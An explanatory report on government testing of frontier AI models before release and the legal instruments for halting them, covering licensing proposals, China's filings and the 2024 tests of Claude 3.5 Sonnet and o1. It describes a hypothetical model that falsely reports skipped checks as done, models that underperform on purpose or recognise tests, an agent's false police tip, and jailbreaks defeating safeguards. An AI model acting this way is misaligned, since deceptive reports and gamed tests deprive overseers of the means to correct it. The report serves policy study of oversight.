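# Government testing of AI models before release, and the legal power to stop a dangerous one

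## What it means for a government to halt a model

Pre-deployment testing means examining an AI model before its developer releases it. In recent years governments have begun to test frontier models this way. These are the most capable general AI models of their time, and they can write text and software, answer expert questions and operate computers. Building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific survey with more than 100 expert contributors. A test shows a government what a model can do and something about how it behaves. To halt the model, the government also needs the legal power to forbid a company to offer it, use it or continue developing it.

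Other industries often join the two. The American road safety agency runs cars into walls, shares the data with the public and prescribes national standards, as the Associated Press noted in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The same article describes an AI industry that largely polices itself. Three public bodies do much of the official work on frontier models in Britain, the United States and the European Union:

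- UK AISI, the British AI Security Institute, is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that tests leading models before and after release. It was the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the government renamed it, as techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) records.
- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is the unit of the US Commerce Department that evaluates models under voluntary agreements with their developers. By November 2026 it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.
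- The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models. It can draw on powers to evaluate models, demand information and corrective measures, and apply sanctions, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page.

### From training to release

A frontier model begins as a large collection of text and other data. During pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. Developers then refine the model with feedback and further examples, a stage called post-training, and alternate this work with tests until the model meets their specifications. Bengio and colleagues stress that the steps overlap in practice. A state could intervene at this point by forbidding a training run or demanding a risk assessment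 before it starts. A halt here can undo almost everything, because the weights are on the developer's own machines and nobody outside has used them, but it delays the developer. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said on 30 November 2026 that his company would put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quoted him calling that "very substantial" in a race where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

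Next, the developer can use the model inside the company, before releasing it or without ever doing so. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that companies increasingly use their best models internally to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. Drug companies must submit trial protocols and results to the American regulator before and during testing, so officials see evidence when the least is known about the risks. By contrast, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that governments get no comparable signal when a company uses an AI model internally.

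Some laws may still apply to a model used only inside the company, depending on how they define "deploy". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) concludes that most of the definitions it examined could cover more than public or commercial release. Amodei has asked Congress to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists among his proposals a mandatory risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to build its successor. If a halt comes after internal use has begun, the company can switch the model off, but the software and research the model has contributed will remain and may already have shaped the next model.

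Some models next go through a limited release, in which the developer gives access to chosen customers or researchers and monitors how they use the model. The developer knows who its users are and can cut any of them off. A government can intervene at this stage without changing the model, by influencing who gets access. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to stagger the release of its model GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. The administration needed no legal authority for this because it was a request.

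Most frontier models from the large American companies run on the developer's servers, and the public uses them over the internet through a website or an application programming interface (API). Because the model never leaves the company's computers, the developer can monitor use, add a filter overnight or withdraw the model altogether. This is why the United States could shut down two released models in June 2026. After a withdrawal, customers lose products they have built on the model, and other developers may still have some of its abilities through distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's answers. Bengio and colleagues note that distillation can spread advanced capabilities even from models whose weights stay private.

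A government cannot halt a model in the same way once its developer has published the weights, because anyone can then download the model and run it on their own hardware. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains that others can copy, modify, host and share it without the developer's knowledge. An order could make the developer delete its own download page, but it could not remove the copies, many of them in other countries and on private machines. Users can also strip out the refusals that the developer trained into the model, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that other people's later improvements can make a published model considerably more capable than it was when its developer tested it. CAISI has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released as open weights on 16 June 2026, but no American order can recall that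 model, whatever such an assessment finds.

The power to halt open models matters because they do not lag far behind closed ones. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The best models on that test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance. Scoring well on such a test is some way from building a weapon, but a state with doubts about such a model has to act before publication. Access can be limited, for example to researchers, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends opening it in stages so that developers and defenders can watch uptake at each one. A government can still stop the release at any stage before full publication.

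### Three findings that could justify a halt

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause grave harm whatever the model's aims, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. Testers give the model tasks of that kind and count its successes. One clean success that others can repeat shows that the model has the capability. Failure is weaker evidence, because the model might have succeeded with better instructions or tools.

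Finding a dangerous capability does not by itself lead to a halt, because the developer can add safeguards that stop users from accessing the capability. In 2025, several companies released new models with extra safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

A model's safeguards may fail. A tester may find a prompt that gets around the model's refusals, a technique known as jailbreaking, and obtain output that should have been withheld. Such evidence is easy to check, since the developer can run the same prompt. The developer can also fix the flaw and show that the prompt no longer works, but nobody can show that no other prompt would. Safeguards are weak protection for a model with published weights, so a dangerous capability alone may be reason enough to stop publication.

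Misalignment means that a model pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developer did not intend. It is the hardest finding to prove because it requires showing what a model tends to do and why, including in situations that no one has tested. The Associated Press mentions a case in which an AI agent (a model that carries out many steps on its own) sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. No one can tell from the tip alone whether the agent made an honest error, misread its instructions or followed an aim that nobody gave it. Models often state falsehoods with confidence, so a false report is weak evidence of deception until someone shows that the model had the correct information.

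Judging whether an AI agent acted safely takes a record of everything it did and a method for reading that record. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist interviewed by the Associated Press, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests check only whether the final booking is correct. An agent can pass that check after making a huge mistake along the way, which only a review of all its steps would reveal. The AP also reports that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

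A good result is no easier to interpret. If a developer finds deception, retrains the model and then finds none, the training may have removed the fault, or it may have taught the model to avoid the particular behaviour being tested. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Capability tests have a similar problem, since a model can underperform on purpose, but a single success still shows that the model has the capability. A single lie in a misalignment test does not establish how often the model would lie to real users or what would follow if it did.

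The legal case for halting a model is harder to make over misalignment than over a dangerous capability. An official who finds that a model can break into a power company's network can name the harm. An official who finds that a model misreports its own work in a small share of tests has to argue that a small deception now could lead to a serious danger later. The testing bodies' official remits reflect this difference. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, directs the unit to "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. UK AISI says its research includes alignment, meaning how reliably systems behave as intended, and the control of systems that may be misaligned. A government whose testers concentrate on weapons and hacking may never have the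 evidence it would need to halt a model for misalignment.

### The legal instruments, from weakest to strongest

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. Governments have six main instruments for requiring a company to hold a model back. They differ most in what happens when the government does nothing.

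| Instrument | What it does | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | The developer lets a public body test the model and can end the arrangement | Release goes ahead |
| Duty to disclose | A law obliges the developer to report set facts about its models | Release goes ahead |
| Review window | The developer waits for a fixed period while a public body examines the model | Release goes ahead when the period ends |
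| Suspension order | An authority orders the developer to stop offering, using or developing a model that the law would otherwise allow | Release goes ahead |
| Court injunction | A judge orders the developer to stop, at the request of a party with a legal claim | Release goes ahead |
| Licence | The developer may not release the model until an authority approves it | No release |

Most of the testing in the United States takes place under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 CAISI announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover evaluations before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Duties to disclose are newer. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models call for periodic private reports. Charnock and colleagues discuss these reports and propose that those on internal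 use should cover a model's capabilities, its uses, the safety measures around it and the company's governance. Such reports can alert an official to a danger but don't give the official any means of acting on it.

A review window only delays a model's release. If the examiners find a serious fault on the last day, they need a further power, or the developer's consent, to hold the model back after the window closes.

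An authority can halt a model with a suspension order only if the order has a legal ground. A law must give the authority power over the company and that kind of model, and the facts must meet the law's test, such as a threat to national security or a breach of a safety duty. The authority must show that both conditions are met, and the developer can usually challenge the order in court. A court can also halt a model by issuing an injunction. The judge has then already weighed the claim, at least provisionally, and a company that disobeys risks punishment for contempt. An injunction is therefore harder to resist than an authority's order, but it is often harder to get, because a court cannot act until someone brings a case that the law recognises.

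Under a licensing system, the developer must satisfy regulators that a model may be released, instead of regulators having to show that it is dangerous. If the regulators delay or have doubts, the model stays off the market. This matters a great deal for misalignment. When the evidence is unclear, a licensing system tends to hold a model back, while a system of suspension orders tends to allow its release, even if officials in both systems have the same test results.

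A company that depends on the government's goodwill may treat a request as an order. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared the following month. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, a commentary for the legal publication Lawfare, calls this voluntary arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The difference between a request and an order matters again when a company refuses, because a court will then ask which law the government is relying on.

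### An invented case

In this hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a frontier model on its own servers in three weeks, and its staff already use the model. The company and a government institute test the model separately, and both find that it sometimes deceives its supervisors about what it has done. For example, when asked to check a piece of software, it reports that the check is complete although the record of its actions shows that it skipped the work. The developer retrains the model, repeats its own tests and sees no more deception. It believes the fault is gone and keeps its release date. Who could order a delay, and on what grounds?

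Nobody has been harmed, and the company has hidden nothing from the institute. The institute's evidence concerns a version of the model that the company no longer intends to release, so it would need access to the new version and time to repeat its tests within the three weeks. Its scientists may suspect that the retrained model has only learned to pass the tests, but they cannot yet show it. Whether the model also has a dangerous capability is a separate question, and under some laws officials may have no power to intervene unless it does. If the company planned to publish the weights, an order could keep the model out of circulation only if it came within those three weeks.

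## 2023: approval before release is proposed in the West and adopted in China

Under a licensing system, the developer in the invented case could not release its retrained model until it had convinced an authority that the model no longer deceives anyone. Several people proposed such a system to the US Congress in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention, but Congress did not adopt it. China introduced approval before release that August, mainly to control what AI services tell the public.

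### Three American proposals

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that Congress should set up an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and withdraw licences where necessary, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. His wording left open whether the agency would license a company, a training run or a finished model. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* objected that licensing alone would not provide effective oversight, especially if it applied only above a certain scale. Fortune (2025) contrasted Altman's 2023 testimony with his 2025 appearance, when he asked senators for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

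In *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues worked out the idea in more detail. They proposed a licence for releasing a frontier model widely and possibly another for developing one, both only for the highest-risk activities. A developer would get the release licence by showing that it met a set of safety standards, and would keep it only while it still met them. The development licence might require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. They wanted the rules to cover development because thieves can steal a model before its release and because companies use models internally that they may never sell. They compared this with the American rules on experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before anyone may fly them. They did not say which agency should decide, but they expected a supervisory authority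 to be able to revoke licences, as financial regulators can with banks.

Their proposal also dealt with misalignment more directly than the others. The safety standards they listed included tests of "controllability", which means much the same as alignment. They wanted these tests to cover a model's ability to deceive its evaluators and escape oversight. They admitted that such tests might be harder than tests for dangerous capabilities, and that the methods still needed research. If Congress had adopted these standards, the developer in the invented case could have missed its release date because of the model's deception alone.

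In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for legislation. The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), archived by AGORA, covers companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. These companies would register with an independent oversight body, which could audit them. To get a licence, they would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. The framework includes no explicit power to revoke a licence or reject a particular model. A company with a sound testing programme might therefore have kept its licence and released a model that its own tests had found to be deceptive.

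Encode Justice, a youth campaign group, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported a similar tiered licensing system. Blumenthal hoped to finish a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation* (2023). Congress never enacted the framework, but bills in 2025 and 2026 proposed licensing again.

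### How a veto produces evidence

Advocates of licensing often pointed to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examined whether the comparison holds. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to test a product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. Many laws grant only one of these powers, either to require tests or to restrict who may enter a market, but Carpenter and Ezell argue that the two reinforce each other.

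The veto changes a firm's behavior long before the regulator decides. A firm that expects to profit from a product is usually satisfied with less evidence than the regulator wants, but if it cannot sell without approval, it runs the extra trials and uses the methods the regulator specifies. Most of the cost of approval therefore comes from the experiments rather than the official decision. A firm also has reason to behave well with its current product because it will need the same regulator's approval for the next one. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts this with the AI industry, where a rich company can often treat fines as a routine expense.

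The developer in the invented case behaved as the theory predicts an unregulated firm would. It retrained its model, repeated its own tests and stopped when the results looked good. A licensing authority could require new tests that the developer had not seen during retraining, and the developer would have to take part to release the model. The incentive to take part weakens after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

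The system works for drugs because several conditions hold, and Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets them yet.

| What approval needs | Drugs | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A stable product | A molecule with a legal definition | Developers and customers can alter a model's behaviour after approval with further training or new tools |
| Harms that tests can measure | Known harms, such as liver damage, with established statistics | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
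| Tests that the regulator can observe | Firms register their drugs before trials, and outside scientists take part | Developers share little about their models and document their tests inconsistently |
| No easy way around the regulator | Doctors and insurers mostly keep to approved drugs | Small or foreign developers may escape notice, though large training runs are hard to hide |

Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of measurable harms perhaps the most serious obstacle. In a drug trial, researchers count known harms among many patients and estimate how likely each one is. Testers who try to provoke an AI model into misbehaving can look only for failures they have imagined. Carpenter and Ezell cite the American stress tests of housing finance before the crash of 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They add that an advanced model, unlike a molecule, may behave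 well only during tests. The authority could use its veto to force the hypothetical developer to provide more evidence about deception and still get misleading results.

An abandoned model may also remain dangerous because someone could steal its weights and use them, whereas a failed drug usually goes unused. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should begin earlier, for instance before a large training run.

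Carpenter and Ezell do not think these problems are permanent. A 1906 American law let the government remove drugs from sale but not block most of them beforehand. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved. AI regulation could develop in the same way, with reporting duties first and approval later. The two acknowledge, however, that a catastrophe might come before regulators had learned enough to prevent it.

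### Objections and replies

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan opposed licensing from the start. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), they argued that malicious developers would ignore the requirement. Governments could catch them only by monitoring data centres, which would become harder as training became cheaper. The cost of training an image recognition system to a fixed standard had fallen by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, could be trained for less than $1 million. They thought licensing would delay malicious developers by a few years at most.

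Their argument concerns the cost of matching an existing model. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the cost of building the best new one has been rising. The companies that supply the computing power can see a training run on that scale, so a licence could delay a leading company's newest model, as in the invented case, even if it could not stop others from building something equivalent later. The value of the delay depends largely on whether researchers would use it to develop better tests for misalignment.

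Kapoor and Narayanan also warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. They thought licensing would concentrate the market in a few companies and let those companies dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders. They called the lobbying for licences a form of capture. The charge had some merit because OpenAI's chief executive was the best-known advocate of licensing and *Frontier AI Regulation* had co-authors from OpenAI and Microsoft.

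Anderljung and colleagues accepted that regulation can strengthen established companies. They suggested a waiting period before officials could take jobs in the industry, advice from independent experts, and subsidies to help smaller developers comply. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff. Rules for officials don't reduce the cost of compliance, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. Congress could exempt small developers by licensing only the most expensive models, but then weaker models would not be examined.

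Other critics said that regulators had no agreed test of safety. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a Stanford HAI policy brief, warned that turning a phrase such as "dangerous capabilities" into a usable standard might not be technically feasible in some cases. It recommended incident reporting and outside audits with government oversight, which would teach officials about the risks without requiring a much larger government. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised a similar objection in July 2026, after the government had intervened over models from Anthropic and OpenAI, complaining that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release".

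Supporters of approval reply that requiring it helps to create the missing tests, as it did with drugs. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approval regulation, recommends that governments take several preparatory measures before applying it to frontier models. The supporters' reply is more convincing for dangerous capabilities than for misalignment. Institutes can already measure a model's hacking skill, but no developer can yet prove that a model would never deceive its supervisors. An authority that demanded such proof would have to refuse every model or settle for weaker evidence.

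Developers could also challenge a licensing system in court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment's protection of free speech might cover some models or their output but would not rule out regulation. An American licensing agency would need proper legal authority, and the government would have to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. That definition would matter most when the government revoked a license, because the developer could claim that the state was taking away something the developer already held.

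### China's filing system

China developed its rules from earlier controls on online content. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file them with the authorities and assess their security, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's survey of the country's AI rules (解, 任 and 周, 2026). Separate rules on synthetic text, voices and images extended the filing duty in January 2023. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, cover services that generate content for the public in mainland China. Providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and a filing. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) reports that the measures also require respect for "core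 socialist values".

According to Sabio's guide for foreign companies, *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (2026), a company must file a model that it has developed, adapted or installed on its own systems. An application that calls a model already on file needs only a simpler registration with the local authorities.

The provider then tests the service. In February 2024 TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, set out what the test should involve. The provider prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, which include inciting the overthrow of the state, ethnic discrimination and breaches of privacy. Human assessors put at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. The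 second limit prevents a provider from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject. The provider must also have people check a sample of at least 4,000 items of training data, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable. A national standard with the same purpose took effect in November 2025.

The provider files through its local cyberspace office, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, completes the process. The provider must then display the model's name and filing number in its product. The Chinese term means filing rather than licensing, but Qian notes in *China's AI Landscape* that companies must file public-facing models before launch. The filing therefore works much like a licence for the services it covers.

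None of the 31 risks covers a model deceiving its supervisors, having hidden aims, or behaving differently when tested. The assessors judge the content of answers, so a model that falsely claims to have checked software could pass every test. The system would also miss much else in the invented case. Sabio notes that it generally does not cover a model used only by a company's employees. The registry lists families of models and rarely shows new versions, according to Qian, who found that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models shared one entry. Chinese officials could delay a new service by withholding its filing number, but the required tests would give them no evidence of misalignment.

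The regulator had completed filings for 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, including 133 in the previous two months, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). Another 955 applications had registered locally. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) recorded 748 filed services at the end of 2025. These figures count services, so they do not show how many models China has or how many the regulator turned away. The pace in the latest two months shows that a state can require approval for AI services and still approve more than two a day, at least when the tests mostly concern content.

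Under the interim measures, Chinese authorities can also order a provider to suspend a service that has already launched if a violation is serious or the provider refuses to correct it. In July 2026 the regulator announced that the first stage of an enforcement campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), the monthly bulletin of the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree.

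### Italy blocks ChatGPT

Italy halted ChatGPT months before China's rules took effect, using a data protection law that was not written for AI. On 30 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a fault in ChatGPT had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting vast amounts of personal data for training, had not informed the people whose data it collected, and did not check users' ages. It said ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people.

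The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, allows national authorities to temporarily or permanently ban the processing of personal data. OpenAI could not run ChatGPT in Italy without such data, so it blocked Italian users. In April the Garante listed the changes it required, and OpenAI restored the service on the 28th after improving its privacy information, adding an age check and giving people a way to object to the use of their data in training.

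The Garante could act quickly because it did not have to prove its case in court first. It dealt with OpenAI directly because the company had no European headquarters. OpenAI has since made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users, so the Irish authority would now normally take the lead. Data protection powers would be of little use in the invented case, because a false report about a software check does not breach anyone's privacy. If the model had lied about a named person, an authority might have had legal grounds to act, since the law requires personal data to be accurate.

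### What Western governments chose

In November 2023 the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. A smaller group of governments, without China, then agreed with leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that public bodies should help to test new models before and after release. The agreement had no legal force, so no government could use it to delay the release of a model that did badly in testing.

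The United States had gone a little further that week. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which drew on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that allows the government to demand information from industry. Companies training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department, describe how they protected the model's weights, and provide the results of tests in which people had tried to make it misbehave. The order's definition of a potentially dangerous model included models that could help with weapons or hacking, or evade human control through deception.

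A developer above that threshold might therefore have had to report test results like those in the invented case. Officials could have asked it to delay release, but the order gave them no power to require a delay. Carpenter and Ezell cite the order as an example of a rule that requires developers to report test results but does not make approval depend on them. Biden could not have created a general licensing system by executive order, because such an order can only direct agencies to use powers Congress has already granted.

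Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. The report describes a shift in federal policy since then from AI safety, including the alignment of models with human values, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. The rescission ended the order's reporting requirement, and federal officials again had to rely on what developers agreed to show them.

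## 2024 and 2025: the first government tests before release

British and American officials began testing frontier models before release while Biden's order was still in force. UK AISI's first results, announced in May 2024, came from models that were already public, according to its *Fourth progress report*. UK AISI tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it that June, and shared the results with the American institute. By December the two institutes had jointly tested two more models before release, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The developers provided all these unreleased models voluntarily and remained free to release them whatever the testers found.

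### The testing agreements

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), which became CAISI the following year, announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after release. The institute and the companies would study how to measure and reduce risks together, and the institute planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements.

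Both companies kept control of their release dates. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding, and NIST's account of them mentions no power to delay a model. If US AISI had found a model dangerous, it could only have urged the company to wait. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements also did not provide for telling the public about the tests, and that some frontier developers had not signed one.

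CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI partly closed the second gap. NIST said it had also renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from across government may take part. NIST describes their purpose as sharing information and encouraging "voluntary product improvements", so each company decides what to fix and when to release. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that Meta had still not signed in late June, when the White House was urging it to submit its models for review.

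### What the developer provides

A developer that promises the government access to a model can still choose whether to provide an early version or a nearly finished one, whether to include its safeguards, and whether to explain how it trained the model. These choices affect how much the government can learn from a test.

Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, so test results may not apply to the version that customers get. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that the version of o1 they tested lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public version. It also had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. The testers adapted their software to help the model recover from these errors, and warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher.

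Safeguards also complicate testing. When a model refuses to write an attack program, testers learn that the refusal worked, but not whether the model could have written the program. They need a version that does not refuse, to measure the capability, and the version customers will use, to measure the safeguards. By 2026 developers were frequently giving CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST.

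UK AISI may have had much less access in June 2024. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, inferred that the institute had only the shallowest access, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. That inference may be wrong, since it rests on Anthropic's silence. But it is reasonable to worry that testers may miss abilities that users later find, because users have far more time and can apply techniques that nobody knew at the time of the test.

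The institutes said they had "a limited period" with each of the two models they tested jointly, but didn't say how many days. They wrote that with more time and resources they could have tried more ways of running the models and reached firmer conclusions. They also wanted to observe the models in ordinary use, which they could do only after release.

### From first trial to report

The institutes followed similar steps in both joint tests. Staff first ran the model on a set of practice tasks and checked the results for faults in their own setup, such as a poorly worded instruction that made the model fail a task it could do. They corrected the faults and ran the full set of tests. In the o1 test, some problems remained, so they went back to the practice tasks, made further corrections and ran the full set again. They then reviewed the results and wrote their report.

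In many of the tests, the institutes ran the model as an agent. Their software sent the model a description of the task, a list of available tools and a record of every step so far. The model replied with its next action, such as a command to search a file. The software ran that command on an isolated virtual computer, added the outcome to the record and sent everything back. This continued until the model submitted an answer or reached the step limit. In the hacking tasks, the answer was usually a "flag", a random string of characters hidden in the target system, so a program could check the answer.

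Other parts of the tests relied more on specialists, who watched the models work and judged their strengths and weaknesses. For o1, US AISI had help from experts at the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed certain hacking tasks, UK AISI gave it hints or corrected its course to find out how much help it would need from a human hacker. Machine learning experts also tried to jailbreak Sonnet.

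Most of the published hacking scores use Pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. This suits hacking because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked and try again if it hasn't. It also gives a higher figure than a single attempt would. On this measure, o1 solved 45% of the American hacking tasks, but its average attempt succeeded about 35% of the time.

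The developers received the initial findings before they released their models, but the institutes published their results only afterwards. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their results on 19 November. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* recorded that the joint test had taken place. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes published their results on 18 December. OpenAI's own safety report, the *o1 System Card* (2024), mentioned the two governments' tests but gave none of their findings, saying the tests were "not included in this report".

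### The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

Newer models have long since surpassed both of these, so the scores are now of historical interest, but they are still worth examining because the institutes described their methods in detail.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four areas (biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards) and o1 in the first three. In each area they compared the new model with models already available to the public, since a model that can do no more than its predecessors is less likely to create a new danger.

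| Test | Institute | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US AISI | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level tasks from a set of 47 hacking challenges | UK AISI | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine learning models (100% = best human improvement) | US AISI | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
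| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

These figures come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. On UK AISI's scale, an apprentice has one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity. The comparison models for o1 included the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Overall, o1 did about as well as models already on the market, except that it solved three cryptography challenges that none of the others could.

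Many of the differences are too small to mean much. UK AISI had only 14 apprentice-level tasks when it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a lead of 36% to 29% came from one task. A month later, the same Sonnet model scored 46% on 13 apprentice-level tasks. The institutes' technical report on o1 gives the model two apprentice-level scores, 46% in the summary and 36% in the detailed results. A regulator who had set a limit of 40% would have had trouble telling whether either model exceeded it.

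In biology, US AISI used 1,166 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory skills, such as correcting a failed procedure or interpreting a DNA sequence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could run programs to analyse them. It was about equal to the experts at reading tables and worse on the other three sets of questions. US AISI noted that the questions covered general laboratory work and did not test knowledge of biological weapons. UK AISI also assessed biology but did not publish its findings.

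The safeguard tests gave the clearest result. US AISI found that publicly available jailbreaks got around Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards in most cases, and UK AISI routinely got past them with a mixture of public and private techniques. The public learned this after Anthropic had released the model. The institutes noted that other models had similar weaknesses and that developers have other ways to prevent misuse. Still, the case shows a limit of the agreements, which did not require anyone to fix failing safeguards before release.

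### What the testers could not conclude

In both technical reports, the institutes warned readers not to treat the results as evidence that a model was "safe or appropriate for release". The tests covered a narrow set of abilities, and the institutes called their findings preliminary. They had also spent far less on running the models than a person would be paid for the same work, so someone with a larger budget might get better results from the models.

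UK AISI was especially cautious about o1, saying it could not estimate the upper limit of the model's hacking ability in the time it had. Most of its test tasks were at the two lowest skill levels on its scale, only two required expert skill, and none matched the work of a state-backed hacking team. A low score would therefore have been more informative than a high one, because a model that solved every task might have been capable of much harder ones.

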